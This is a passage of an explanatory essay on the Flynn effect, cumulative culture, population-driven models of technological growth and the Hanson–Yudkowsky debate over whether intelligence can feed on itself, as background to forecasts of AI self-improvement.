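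Other recent results are just as mixed. Oberleiter, Patzl, Fries and colleagues compared samples totalling 19,474 German secondary pupils and found that their scores for reasoning with figures fell by about 5 points a decade between 2012 and 2022. Norwegians' scores on this type of task held steady. In *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025) studied 204 air force pilots and air traffic controllers in Austria. Scores on all twelve subtests rose between 1992 and 2007, by 1 to 24 points a decade. The exact figures mean little, because the sample was small and everyone in it had passed a strict selection process.

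### Which skills improved

A single IQ score hides large differences between skills. In a lecture, Flynn, in *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, broke down the gains that American children made on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, a widely used test with about ten sections. These are some of the results for the years from 1947 to 2002:

| Subtest | Gain (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| Information (general knowledge) | 2 |
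| Arithmetic | 2 |
| Vocabulary | 4 |
| Comprehension | 11 |
| Block Design (copying a pattern with blocks) | 16 |
| Coding | 18 |
| Similarities (what two things have in common) | 24 |
| Full test | 18 |

The gain on the full test is larger than the average gain on the subtests because fewer people are somewhat above average at everything than at one thing.

Children improved a great deal at solving problems on the spot but little at what schools teach most directly. Similarly, on national school tests, American fourth- and eighth-graders gained the equivalent of almost 7 IQ points in mathematics between 1973 and 2000, but twelfth-graders gained nothing. Flynn concludes that children were learning the mechanics of mathematics earlier but ended up no better at algebra and geometry than their grandparents.

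This pattern is a problem for the view that the Flynn effect raised *g*, the factor common to different mental tests. Information, Arithmetic, Vocabulary and Similarities all depend heavily on *g*, so a rise in *g* should have lifted all four. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier found in 2013 that gains tended to be smaller on tests more closely related to *g*, and Pietschnig and Voracek found the same in their worldwide data. Pietschnig and Voracek's result is less secure because they assumed that tests of knowledge are the most closely related to *g* and tests of fluid reasoning the least, whereas many psychologists would rank a good test of fluid reasoning among the most closely related.

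Flynn argues that *g* describes differences between people at one time and need not describe changes over time. He compares it to the decathlon. In any given year, good sprinters also tend to be good high jumpers, so a statistician would find a general factor of athletic ability. But if a country becomes obsessed with the 100 metres, sprint times will improve over thirty years while high jumps stay the same. The general factor will remain, because good sprinters will still tend to be good high jumpers.

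Giangrande and colleagues tested this on 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, who took the Wechsler test repeatedly as children between 1957 and 1999. They estimated how much a common factor had risen, then checked each subtest for gains that the factor didn't explain. A model with only the common factor gave a rise of 3.1 points a decade, but eight of the eleven subtests had risen by either more or less than it implied. These discrepancies were small to moderate, so the results don't rule out a link between the gains and *g*. The model also fitted the data rather poorly.

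Giangrande and colleagues disagree with psychologists who call gains "hollow" when they aren't gains in *g*. They point out that iodine deficiency and head injuries don't harm all mental skills in proportion to *g* either, and doctors don't call that damage hollow. This seems right, since a skill can be real and useful without being general. But a real gain in some skills isn't enough to show that people have become more intelligent across the board.

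A test might also measure different things in different generations. Suppose two people have the same underlying ability, and one was born in 1930 and the other in 1970. On a fair test they should have the same expected score in every section. If the younger one does better on Similarities just because of when he grew up, their totals aren't directly comparable. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues checked several older data sets in 2004 and found that people of equal ability from different generations did not have equal expected scores. Increases in the abilities behind the tests could not by themselves explain the rise in scores. Nordmo and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about the Norwegian scores and advise against comparing them across years without a correction.

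### Flynn's great-grandparents

Flynn thought his discovery led to absurd conclusions if taken at face value. Projecting a gain of 0.3 points a year back to 1900 gives the schoolchildren of that time an average IQ of about 70 by today's norms. The faster gains on Similarities and on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern, would put the average at 50. With either average, about half the population or more would count as intellectually disabled. But Americans in 1900 followed baseball and filled in scorecards, and soldiers in the First World War improvised to stay alive in the trenches.

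His answer is that people in 1900 were as intelligent as people now but had different habits of thought. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a child in 1900 would probably have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The examiner wants to hear that both are mammals, which a farm child would have thought true but unimportant. In the early 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria gave peasants in remote parts of the Soviet Union this puzzle: bears are white where there is always snow, there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, so what colour are the bears there? One man replied that he had only seen black bears and did not talk about things he had not seen. He could reason, but he declined to do so from a premise that someone had made up.

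Scoring rules turn this difference in habits into a large difference in IQ. On Similarities, an answer that names a use or a concrete property earns half marks at best. Flynn calculates that if the children of 1900 had answered this way, even the best would have scored no higher than the 25th percentile of modern 14-year-olds, and the average child would have had an IQ of 70. For Raven's, he relies on a study of how 60 children did on the test as their reasoning developed. About 20 of the test's 60 items needed formal thought, which means reasoning about relations between rules instead of about things. People who had never needed to think like that could hardly have got more than 40 items right, which is only the 38th percentile for American 14-year-olds around 1982.

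These are reconstructions, since nobody gave the Wechsler test to children in 1900. They show that habits of thought could account for a gap of 30 points, but do not establish that they did. Flynn also concedes that habits do not explain the whole gain on Similarities, and he thinks people have become better at solving new problems on the spot. Still, his account explains why Arithmetic and Vocabulary barely moved, which a general increase in brainpower would not. It also explains why people did not find their parents slow. Flynn imagines a recent graduate discussing a novel with his grandfather, who also finished high school. Neither would have to make allowances for the other, though the grandson would be better at abstract puzzles and the grandfather might not see the point of them.

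If Flynn is right, most of the gain comes from learning and not from individual ability. People learned without explicit lessons, through schools, jobs and a culture full of scientific categories. The psychologist Ainsley Mitchum gives a modern example in Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?*. When he told his grandmother, who had grown up with physical buttons, to hit the start button on her computer screen, she banged the mouse against the screen.

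### The proposed causes

Schooling is the obvious candidate to explain the gains. Americans in 1900 had spent an average of about seven years in school, while about half of today's adults have some education beyond high school. Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains among adults than among children, and larger gains where income per person grew faster, both of which fit this explanation. But schools mostly teach knowledge, and people gained least in knowledge. Some researchers have also found gains in infants, who have not been to school.

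Better food and health could explain the infants' gains. People have also grown taller, and *Secular trends in physical growth, biological maturation, and intelligence in children* treats height and IQ as parallel trends with some of the same likely causes. The slow gains of the 1940s might reflect wartime hunger and stress, though Pietschnig and Voracek did not test this. They also cite rural Kenya, where scores rose by 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998, too early for computers or video games to have been the cause. If hunger and disease had been holding scores down, the poorest scorers should have gained the most. In Denmark they did, at least from the 1950s to the 1980s, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*. However, an analysis of 1.7 million test results, described in Scientific American, found that the top 5 per cent of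 pupils in the United States gained as fast as everyone else, though few of them can have been malnourished.

Smaller families may have raised IQ because parents with fewer children can give each of them more attention. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* cites Norwegian work in which the disappearance of large families explained part of the rise. But Pietschnig and Voracek found that from 1960 onwards, IQ rose faster where birth rates were higher, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. National birth rates are a crude measure of family size, but this finding makes it unlikely that smaller families caused most of the rise.

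Several smaller causes probably contributed. Removing lead from petrol and paint may have added 4 or 5 points in the United States since the 1970s, but it can't explain earlier gains, which came while lead exposure was increasing. People have also become more willing to guess on multiple-choice tests, though gains remain when researchers account for guessing. Joseph Rodgers, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, suspects four or five main causes, so that when one weakens the others keep scores rising. This would explain why the trend lasted so long. It might also explain the stall in rich countries, where Oberleiter and colleagues suggest that better food and medicine may have raised scores as far as they can.

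Better nutrition and less lead poisoning raised individual ability, because children who grow up with enough food and without lead poisoning can work out more unaided. Extra schooling and familiarity with abstract categories mainly changed what people had learned. Nobody yet knows how much of the 30-point gain came from each kind of cause. The small gains on Arithmetic and Vocabulary suggest that the rise in ability was modest in the United States after 1947, but it may have been much larger earlier, and in poorer countries.

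### How ability and environment raise each other

Studies of twins made the Flynn effect look impossible. Identical twins raised in different families end up with very similar IQs as adults, and most psychologists took this to mean that environment has little influence. The psychologist Arthur Jensen calculated that if the correlation between environment and IQ is 0.33, improving a person's environment by one standard deviation adds about 5 IQ points. Young Dutch men in 1982 scored 20 points higher than the previous generation. To account for that gain, their environment would have had to improve by four standard deviations, so the average Dutch home a generation earlier would have been worse than 99.99 per cent of homes in 1982.

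The economist William Dickens and Flynn proposed a solution in 2001. In Flynn's basketball example, identical twins separated at birth are both slightly taller and quicker than average. Each plays a little better than his friends, so he enjoys the game more and practises more, and a coach notices him. Both become very good players. A twin study would attribute all their skill to genes, although most of it came from the practice and coaching that their small genetic advantage led to. Dickens and Flynn call this process the individual multiplier.

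The other half of the model is the social multiplier, in which a rise in the average causes further rises. When television made basketball popular, more people played it and the general standard went up. Players then had to shoot with either hand to stand out. Soon everyone could, and the best players had to learn to pass with either hand too. In the same way, once most people had finished high school, those who wanted to get ahead went to university.

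A stripped-down version of the model takes one line of algebra. Let M be a person's ability and A the average ability of the population:

M = G + bM + cA + u

G is the person's genetic advantage, and u is anything outside the loop that affects everybody, such as better schools. b is the share of a person's own ability, M, that comes back to him through the better surroundings it leads to, and c is the corresponding share for A, the average ability of the people around him. In the difference between two people, cA and u cancel out, so a genetic advantage is multiplied by 1/(1 − b). For the population as a whole, M and A are the same, so a change in u is multiplied by 1/(1 − b − c).

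If b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, which are made-up values, a genetic head start of 5 points becomes 5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 10 points, and twins reared apart will both have it. An outside improvement worth only 4 points raises the average by 4 ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.3) = 20 points, which matches the Dutch gain without assuming that any Dutch home was dreadful.

In this model ability builds on itself but still levels off. If the feedback works in rounds, the first adds 4 points, the second 3.2 and the third 2.56, and the total never exceeds 20. The average would rise without limit only if b and c together reached 1. The loop also works in reverse, so if schools or jobs became less demanding, a small decline in u would turn into a larger decline in scores. The model is therefore compatible with both the rise and the fall in Norway, so neither trend is much of a test of it. The model shows that the evidence from twins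 and from generations can both be right, but someone would have to measure the multipliers directly to show that it is the correct explanation.

### Hanson's extrapolation

Robin Hanson, who had already argued with Yudkowsky in 1998 about how fast machine intelligence could grow, thought that the Flynn effect might provide data on the question. Hanson (2000), in *Re: Intelligence increase*, a message to an internet mailing list on 3 October, treated average IQ as a power of all the computation that humanity has done so far:

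IQ = k × Cᵃ

Here C is the total computation, k is a constant and a is the exponent he wanted to find. The growth rate of IQ is then a times the growth rate of C. Nobody had measured C, so Hanson used two stand-ins: world population, growing by about 1.5 per cent a year, and world product, growing by about 4 per cent. He took IQ to be growing by about 3 per cent a year and arrived at exponents of about 1.4 and 0.5. He then supposed that computers would come to do most of the world's computing, with the total doubling every two years. IQ would then double every 2/a years, which gives 1.4 years or 4 years.

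There are two mistakes in the arithmetic. A growth rate of 3 per cent would give exponents of 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 and 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, not 1.4 and 0.5. More seriously, the Flynn effect is about 3 points a decade. On an average of 100 that is 0.3 per cent a year, so Hanson's rate is ten times too high, perhaps because he took a decade's gain for a year's. With the correct rate the results are very different:

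| Stand-in for computation | Hanson's exponent | Hanson's doubling time for IQ | Corrected exponent | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (1.5% a year) | 1.4 | 1.4 years | 0.2 | 10 years |
| World product (4% a year) | 0.5 | 4 years | 0.075 | 27 years |

Hanson argued that AI would bring a dramatic speed-up but nothing like a superhuman mind overnight, and that no single laboratory would race ahead, because progress would depend on computing all over the world. If the method is sound, the corrected, slower doubling makes both conclusions easier to accept.

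Hanson's formula is weak evidence of what raised IQ scores, because any two quantities that have both grown for a century will yield an exponent, whether or not one caused the other. The formula would give an equally neat exponent for IQ and the number of cars. If schools, food and habits of abstract thought raised the scores, there is no particular reason to expect more computing power to raise them further. The formula also fails for the later Norwegian cohorts, whose scores fell while population and world product kept growing. Hanson acknowledged that the trend might be linear, in which case he expected future growth to be linear too. The data hardly distinguish linear from exponential growth, because a century of growth at 0.3 per cent a year takes an IQ of 100 to 130 if it is linear and to 135 if it compounds.

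### Why IQ cannot double

Even if the fit were perfect, it would be unclear what doubling an IQ means. An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above average. On a normal curve, about one person in 76 billion would score that high, and only about a ninth that many people are now alive. The score would only rank this person above everyone else, without showing that they could think twice as fast or solve twice as many problems as someone with an IQ of 100. Going from 70 to 140 is also a doubling, but it covers 70 points instead of 100, and takes a person from the 2nd percentile to above the 99th.

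The zero on the IQ scale is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Psychologists chose an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 for convenience. If they had chosen 500 and 100, the test results would carry the same information, but an average person would have to rise by 5 standard deviations instead of 6.67 to double their score. About one person in 3.5 million is at least 5 standard deviations above average.

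Hanson's exponents depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. The Flynn effect is 0.02 standard deviations a year, which is 0.3 points on a scale with an average of 100 but 2 points on a scale with an average of 500. Switching from the first scale to the second raises the growth rate from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent and the exponent for population from 0.2 to 0.27, and it shortens the doubling time from 10 years to 7.5. On a scale with an average of zero, the percentage growth rate would be undefined.

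Some measures of thinking do have a true zero. A person can double the number of puzzles they solve in an hour, or the speed at which they solve one. But the choice of puzzles can determine how large the measured gain is. American children gained 24 points on the Similarities subtest and 2 on Arithmetic over the same 55 years.

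## How knowledge sped up while brains stayed the same

Better food and schooling may explain a century of rising test scores, but technological progress has been speeding up for about ten thousand years. According to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, anatomically modern humans have existed for 200,000 years, and technical progress was extremely slow for almost all of that time. Farming, metalworking, writing and cities all appeared within the last 10,000 years, long after brains had reached their modern form, so changes in individual ability can hardly explain the speedup. People did get better at passing on what they knew, and there were many more of them to make discoveries.

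### Cumulative culture

Anthropologists use the term "cumulative culture" for the process in which each generation learns the techniques of the one before and adds to them. To show how much people depend on it, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) imagines a contest between a troop of capuchin monkeys and a group of office workers. Both teams parachute into a remote African forest without equipment, and the team with more survivors after a year wins. The monkeys would probably win, even though the office workers have far bigger brains. Foragers can live well in such a forest because their parents and neighbours taught them which plants are poisonous and how to build a trap, which few people could work out alone before they starved.

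Culture accumulates only if people pass on knowledge faster than they lose it. Language lets a hunter explain a technique to someone who wasn't there to see it. Writing lets people learn from those who have died. Printing made copies cheaper and more numerous, so a fire was much less likely to destroy the last one. Schools help people catch up faster with what others already know.

Specialization lets a society know more without anyone being cleverer. If each person spends ten years learning, a village where everyone learns the same things holds ten years' worth of knowledge, while a hundred specialists who each learn something different hold a thousand years' worth.

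In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding describes how knowledge and tools improve each other, a form of self-improvement that he says happened more between people than inside individual brains. Chollet makes a similar claim, that civilization already improves itself.

### What isolation did to Tasmania

If a society's skills depend on how many people its learners can learn from, an isolated society should lose some of its skills. Tasmania is the best-known test. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea flooded the land bridge and cut them off. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the islanders then lost valuable skills. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal people on the mainland, 200 kilometres away, had nearly all of these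 and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

In Henrich's model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better, through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next generation's model. The average skill, z, changes in each generation by

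Δz = −a + s(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of people in the pool of learners, a is how far the typical learner falls short of the person they copy, and s measures how widely learners' results vary. Harder skills have a larger a. Suppose s is 1, and a is 7 for a simple skill and 10 for a hard one. In a pool of 100,000 people, the simple skill improves by 5.1 units a generation and the hard one by 2.1. If the sea isolates 4,000 of them, their simple skill still improves by 1.9 units a generation, but the hard one gets worse by 1.1 until they give it up. Everyone is as able as before, but a small group produces fewer exceptional learners to make up for what the others get wrong.

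Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the history. They say bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. They also argue that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents and seldom seek out the best craftsman. They found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as a risky environment. Only two linked larger populations to more complex culture.

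Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the model already allows for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only some of the time, skills change more slowly, but the population size below which skills decline stays the same. They also objected to using census figures, because what matters is how many people share information, and neighbouring bands of foragers often share it with each other. Vaesen himself had found, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), that the results of Henrich's model largely held when its assumptions were changed.

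Other evidence is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding societies, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Henrich's group cites laboratory experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes improved over generations of participants when each person could study only one earlier plane, and not when they could study several. An exploratory analysis suggested that people couldn't keep several designs in mind at once.

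The critics probably have the better case on Tasmania, since the loss of one simple tool over thousands of years is weak evidence of a general decline. But the dispute is about whether population size alone explains differences between small societies, and hardly anyone doubts that people learn most of their skills from others.

### More people, more ideas

The evidence for an effect of population is stronger for the world as a whole. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of the last million years out of two old ideas. One is that a new technique takes the same effort to invent however many people end up using it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, makes faster progress. The other comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it reaches the limit that the food supply can support. In steps:

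1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people.
2. Land is limited, so extra people mean less output per head. Population grows until income falls to the level at which it stops growing.
3. Better technology raises that limit. If land accounts for about a third of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people.
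4. So the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size.

Doubling the population then doubles its percentage growth rate. This gives dp/dt = cp², where p is the population and c is a constant, so the growth exponent is 2 and growth is faster than exponential. This feedback depends on the number of minds, so it would work even if nobody ever became more able.

Kremer compared this with estimates of world population. On average, each additional billion people was associated with 0.524 percentage points more annual growth. The last column of the table applies that rule to some of his figures.

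| Year | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year afterwards (%) | Growth by the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.0021 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The early population figures are little better than guesses, but growth was certainly very slow then and much faster later. Kremer got similar results with three other sets of estimates.

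This correlation could still have some other cause, so Kremer also looked at places that had developed separately. The seas that cut off Tasmania also separated the Old World, the Americas and Australia for some ten thousand years. If all four started with similar technology and population densities, the largest should have had the most inventors and made the most progress. By 1500, their technology did rank by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, then Tasmania. If technology had nothing to do with land area, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24. Adding tiny Flinders Island, whose last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them, makes it 1 in 120.

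Kremer then set the constant in his model to match the density of the Old World and calculated the others:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the constant) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model is about right for Australia and Tasmania but gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. It also needs a constant about six times as large as the one that fits the growth of world population. Kremer lists possible reasons, such as differences in the quality of land. Another problem is that a large land mass is also likely to have more species of plants and animals worth domesticating, which would produce the same ranking. With only four or five regions, nobody can separate the effect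 of more species from the effect of more people.

### The break after 1960

If a population's growth rate rose in proportion to its size, the population would become infinite at a definite date. Under Kremer's rule, starting from his estimate of 1.987 billion people in 1930, that would take 1 ÷ (0.00524 × 1.987), or 96 years, which gives 2026. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a similar calculation and, presumably as a joke, named the day as Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. Under Kremer's rule, population should now be growing by more than 4 per cent a year, but it is growing by less than 1 per cent.

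Population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Kremer argues that population can grow only so fast, so once technology improved quickly enough, output grew faster than population and incomes rose. Extra income helps more children survive when people are poor, but at high incomes people have fewer children, partly because time spent raising them means giving up more in wages. The second half of the loop, in which more ideas led to more people, therefore stopped working. When Kremer wrote, he had only two data points after the peak, and one of his statistical tests found little evidence of a break, but the three decades of data since then have clearly confirmed it.

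Kremer also considered a rival model in which technological growth depends only on existing technology, not on people. To match the population record, a doubling of technology in this model would have to make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anywhere near eightfold.

### The idea-production equation

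The first step of Kremer's simple model contains a strong assumption, that a given number of people will raise technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. The economist Charles Jones replaced it in the 1990s with a more general equation:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of knowledge or technology, and dA/dt is how much people add to it per year.
- L is the number of researchers, or of people who might invent something.
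- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ is the duplication exponent. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. At λ = 0.5 they produce only 1.41 times as much, because some of them do the same work or get in one another's way.
- β is the depletion exponent. At β = 0, existing knowledge helps research so much that a fixed number of researchers can keep up the same percentage growth forever. At β = 1, they add the same absolute amount each year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total. Above 1, even the absolute amount shrinks.

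If the population is fixed and β is above zero, growth must slow. Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 1, and knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 per cent a year. The table compares a constant number of researchers with a number that grows by 4 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

| Year | Knowledge, constant researchers | Its growth rate | Researchers if growing | Knowledge, growing researchers | Its growth rate |
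|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 2 | 1% | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.67% | 55 | 7.4 | 2% |

The constant group adds 0.02 every year, so its progress is linear. The growing group sustains exponential growth, but it needs 55 times as many researchers after a century to do so. In general, if the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the growth rate of knowledge settles at

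λn/β

Here that is 0.5 × 4 ÷ 1 = 2 per cent. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Jones thought that technology made exponential population growth possible, which in turn drove the exponential rise in technology. On this view, steady modern progress depends on a steady increase in the number of people looking for ideas.

Kremer used the formula to estimate the exponents. He assumed that technology was growing by 2 per cent a year and population by 1 per cent, and required the equation to fit the older population record too. This gives β = 0.6 and λ = 1.2. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work, whereas Jones and most later writers assume the reverse. The estimate depends on two round growth rates and a guess at land's share of output, so it can't settle whether λ is above 1.

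### Ideas are getting harder to find

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb looked for direct evidence of depletion in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate in a field by the effective number of researchers in it, which they estimated from research spending and wages. If a fixed number of researchers could sustain a fixed growth rate, this ratio would stay constant.

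Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The pace held up for decades, but by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain it as in the early 1970s. Transistor counts alone show smooth exponential progress but not the growing effort behind it. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halved about every 13 years.

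These figures also give a rough value for depletion in chips. An 18-fold rise in researchers over about 43 years is growth of nearly 7 per cent a year, while a doubling of transistors every two years is about 35 per cent. The formula for steady growth then gives β divided by λ as 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2, so a 1 per cent rise in the number of transistors required only 0.2 per cent more researchers. The chip industry was therefore an unusually good place to look for ideas, though they were getting harder to find there too.

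Having more researchers may make each of them less productive. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but nobody knows how much progress this represents. They cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If researchers crowd around the same popular ideas, λ is low, and adding researchers will speed up progress less than proportionally.

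### Hanson's growth modes

Kremer's model produces smooth acceleration, but long-run growth can also look like a series of steps. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits several exponential curves to estimates of world output going back to the first humans. Each curve is a "growth mode" with its own doubling time, and each mode eventually gives way to a much faster one.

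| Growth mode | What doubled | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brains | More than 30 million years |
| Humans as foragers | World output | More than 200,000 years |
| Farming | World output | 900 years |
| Industry | World output | 6 years |

The figure for industry is the rate the fitted curve approaches, which the world economy has not yet sustained for long. Still, the moves to farming and then to industry each made growth more than a hundred times as fast, and neither needed a better brain. If the pattern continued, the next mode would double the economy in days or weeks. Hanson considered this only weak evidence, which seems right, since three transitions are hardly enough to establish a rule. The data are also less independent of Kremer's than they look, because Hanson's output series relies on many of the same population estimates.

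In Kremer's model, growth accelerated because of a loop between people and ideas, and the acceleration ended when that loop broke. In Hanson's, growth is steady within each mode, so further acceleration depends on whether some new invention starts another. The historical estimates are too rough to show which description is better.

### Knowledge, tools and chimpanzees

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this history that "human ability is not constrained by biology". They think people who worry about superintelligence should ask about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from ancient people, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, people today are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, so a better brain alone would not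 be a reason to fear a machine.

Chimpanzees, however, have never been able to use the same knowledge, even when people offered it to them. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, much as they would have raised a child, and she learned to say about four words. Chimpanzees' throats are badly suited to speech, and others have done better with sign language, but none has learned to read a textbook. Vinding, who thinks culture explains most of the gap in power between the two species, accepts that any educated person can learn a good deal of physics and no chimpanzee can. Culture explains why modern people can do more than their ancestors did, since an Ice Age child could probably have learned physics too, but it doesn't explain why a child and a chimpanzee raised in the same house end up so different.

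The question for machines is whether more ability would still make a large difference above the human level. Vinding thinks the biggest step is behind us, since a species can go from no cumulative culture to some only once. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats differences in intelligence as real and important even though they are hard to measure. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make poor predictions about both. This shows that large differences matter, but not that a machine will be as far above us as Mozart was above the shrew.

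In the idea-production equation, more able researchers would mean a larger δ. If δ doubled once and the number of researchers kept growing as before, knowledge would grow faster for a while and then return to its old growth rate, λn/β. With β = 1, the stock of knowledge would end up twice as large as it would otherwise have been. A single improvement in ability would therefore add a great deal of knowledge without causing an explosion. An explosion would require ability to keep rising as knowledge grew, and Yudkowsky finds no such closed loop in human history.

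## Whether human history shows that intelligence does not feed on itself

If Yudkowsky is right that people have never used their intelligence to increase that intelligence, ten thousand years of nearly constant human ability are no guide to machines that can redesign themselves. But if people did find ways to think better, and these led only to steady progress, sceptics have good reason to expect steady progress from AI too.

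### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 1998

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on an internet mailing list in 1998. Hanson (1998) criticized a common picture of the explosion, in which an engineer makes itself 1 per cent smarter and then uses the added intelligence to do it again. If the first improvement takes a month and all the later ones are equally hard, the second takes 1/1.01 months, the third 1/1.01² months, and so on. The times add up to 101 months, so the engineer would become infinitely intelligent in less than eight and a half years.

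Hanson doubted that the task would stay equally hard. An engineer who makes the easiest improvements first will find that the rest take more work. If each is 1 per cent harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra intelligence, so every improvement takes a month and growth is only exponential. If each is 2 per cent harder, growth slows down. Hanson gave the examples of teachers, who cover the most valuable ideas first, so later years of school add less, and factory workers, who get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. IQ scores had also risen steadily without accelerating, and computers had made chip engineers much more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because the chips had become harder to design.

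Yudkowsky (1998) replied that in all these cases the ability that produced the improvements had stayed roughly constant. The Flynn effect improved brains but not evolution, the process that designs them. Moore's law improved computers and design software but not the designers' brains. He also thought that a more intelligent designer would see improvements that had never occurred to it before, so it would keep finding new easy ones.

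Hanson called Yudkowsky's view a theory of a "magic something else". Yudkowsky accepted that test scores, knowledge, communication and design tools had all improved, but he didn't count any of this as feedback, because real intelligence was supposedly something different that had not changed for ages. Hanson wrote that this other thing might be enormously powerful once somebody learned to improve it, but that it might not exist.

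Hanson's complaint is fair, because if no measured gain ever counts as a gain in intelligence, history can't provide evidence against Yudkowsky. But there is independent evidence that brains differ in more than knowledge and tools. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has much the same surroundings as a child but learns far less. Yudkowsky answered with a similar comparison, imagining Neanderthals who boasted of their bigger skulls and sharper stones, and saw no need for "something else", shortly before the Cro-Magnons arrived.

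He went on to predict that, since the period before modern humans had lasted three million years and the present one fifty thousand, the next would last "a few weeks at the most". The pattern does not support this, because fifty thousand years is a sixtieth of three million, and a sixtieth of fifty thousand is about 800 years. The comparison with Neanderthals makes it plausible that a better brain would matter a great deal, but it is little help in estimating how quickly anyone could build one.

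### Chiang: nobody has made anyone else cleverer

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (The New Yorker, 2021), Ted Chiang made the sceptic's case about individuals, using IQ as a convenient single number without endorsing the tests. If intelligence fed on itself, he wrote, someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise another person from 300 to 350, who could then raise someone to 400. He argued that easier cases should already be happening, but although many people have IQs of 130 and some have 160, none of them has raised anyone from 70 to 100 or made an animal more intelligent.

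Chiang's observation has exceptions, because people do sometimes raise each other's IQs. A participant in a discussion on the economics site Econlib pointed out that parents protect their children from lead poisoning and iodine deficiency. Doctors also give thyroid hormone to newborns whose thyroid gland doesn't work, which can prevent severe intellectual disability. But these measures only let a brain develop normally. Nobody has found a way to raise a healthy person's intelligence far above the normal range, so Chiang's observation holds for the kind of improvement that an explosion would need.

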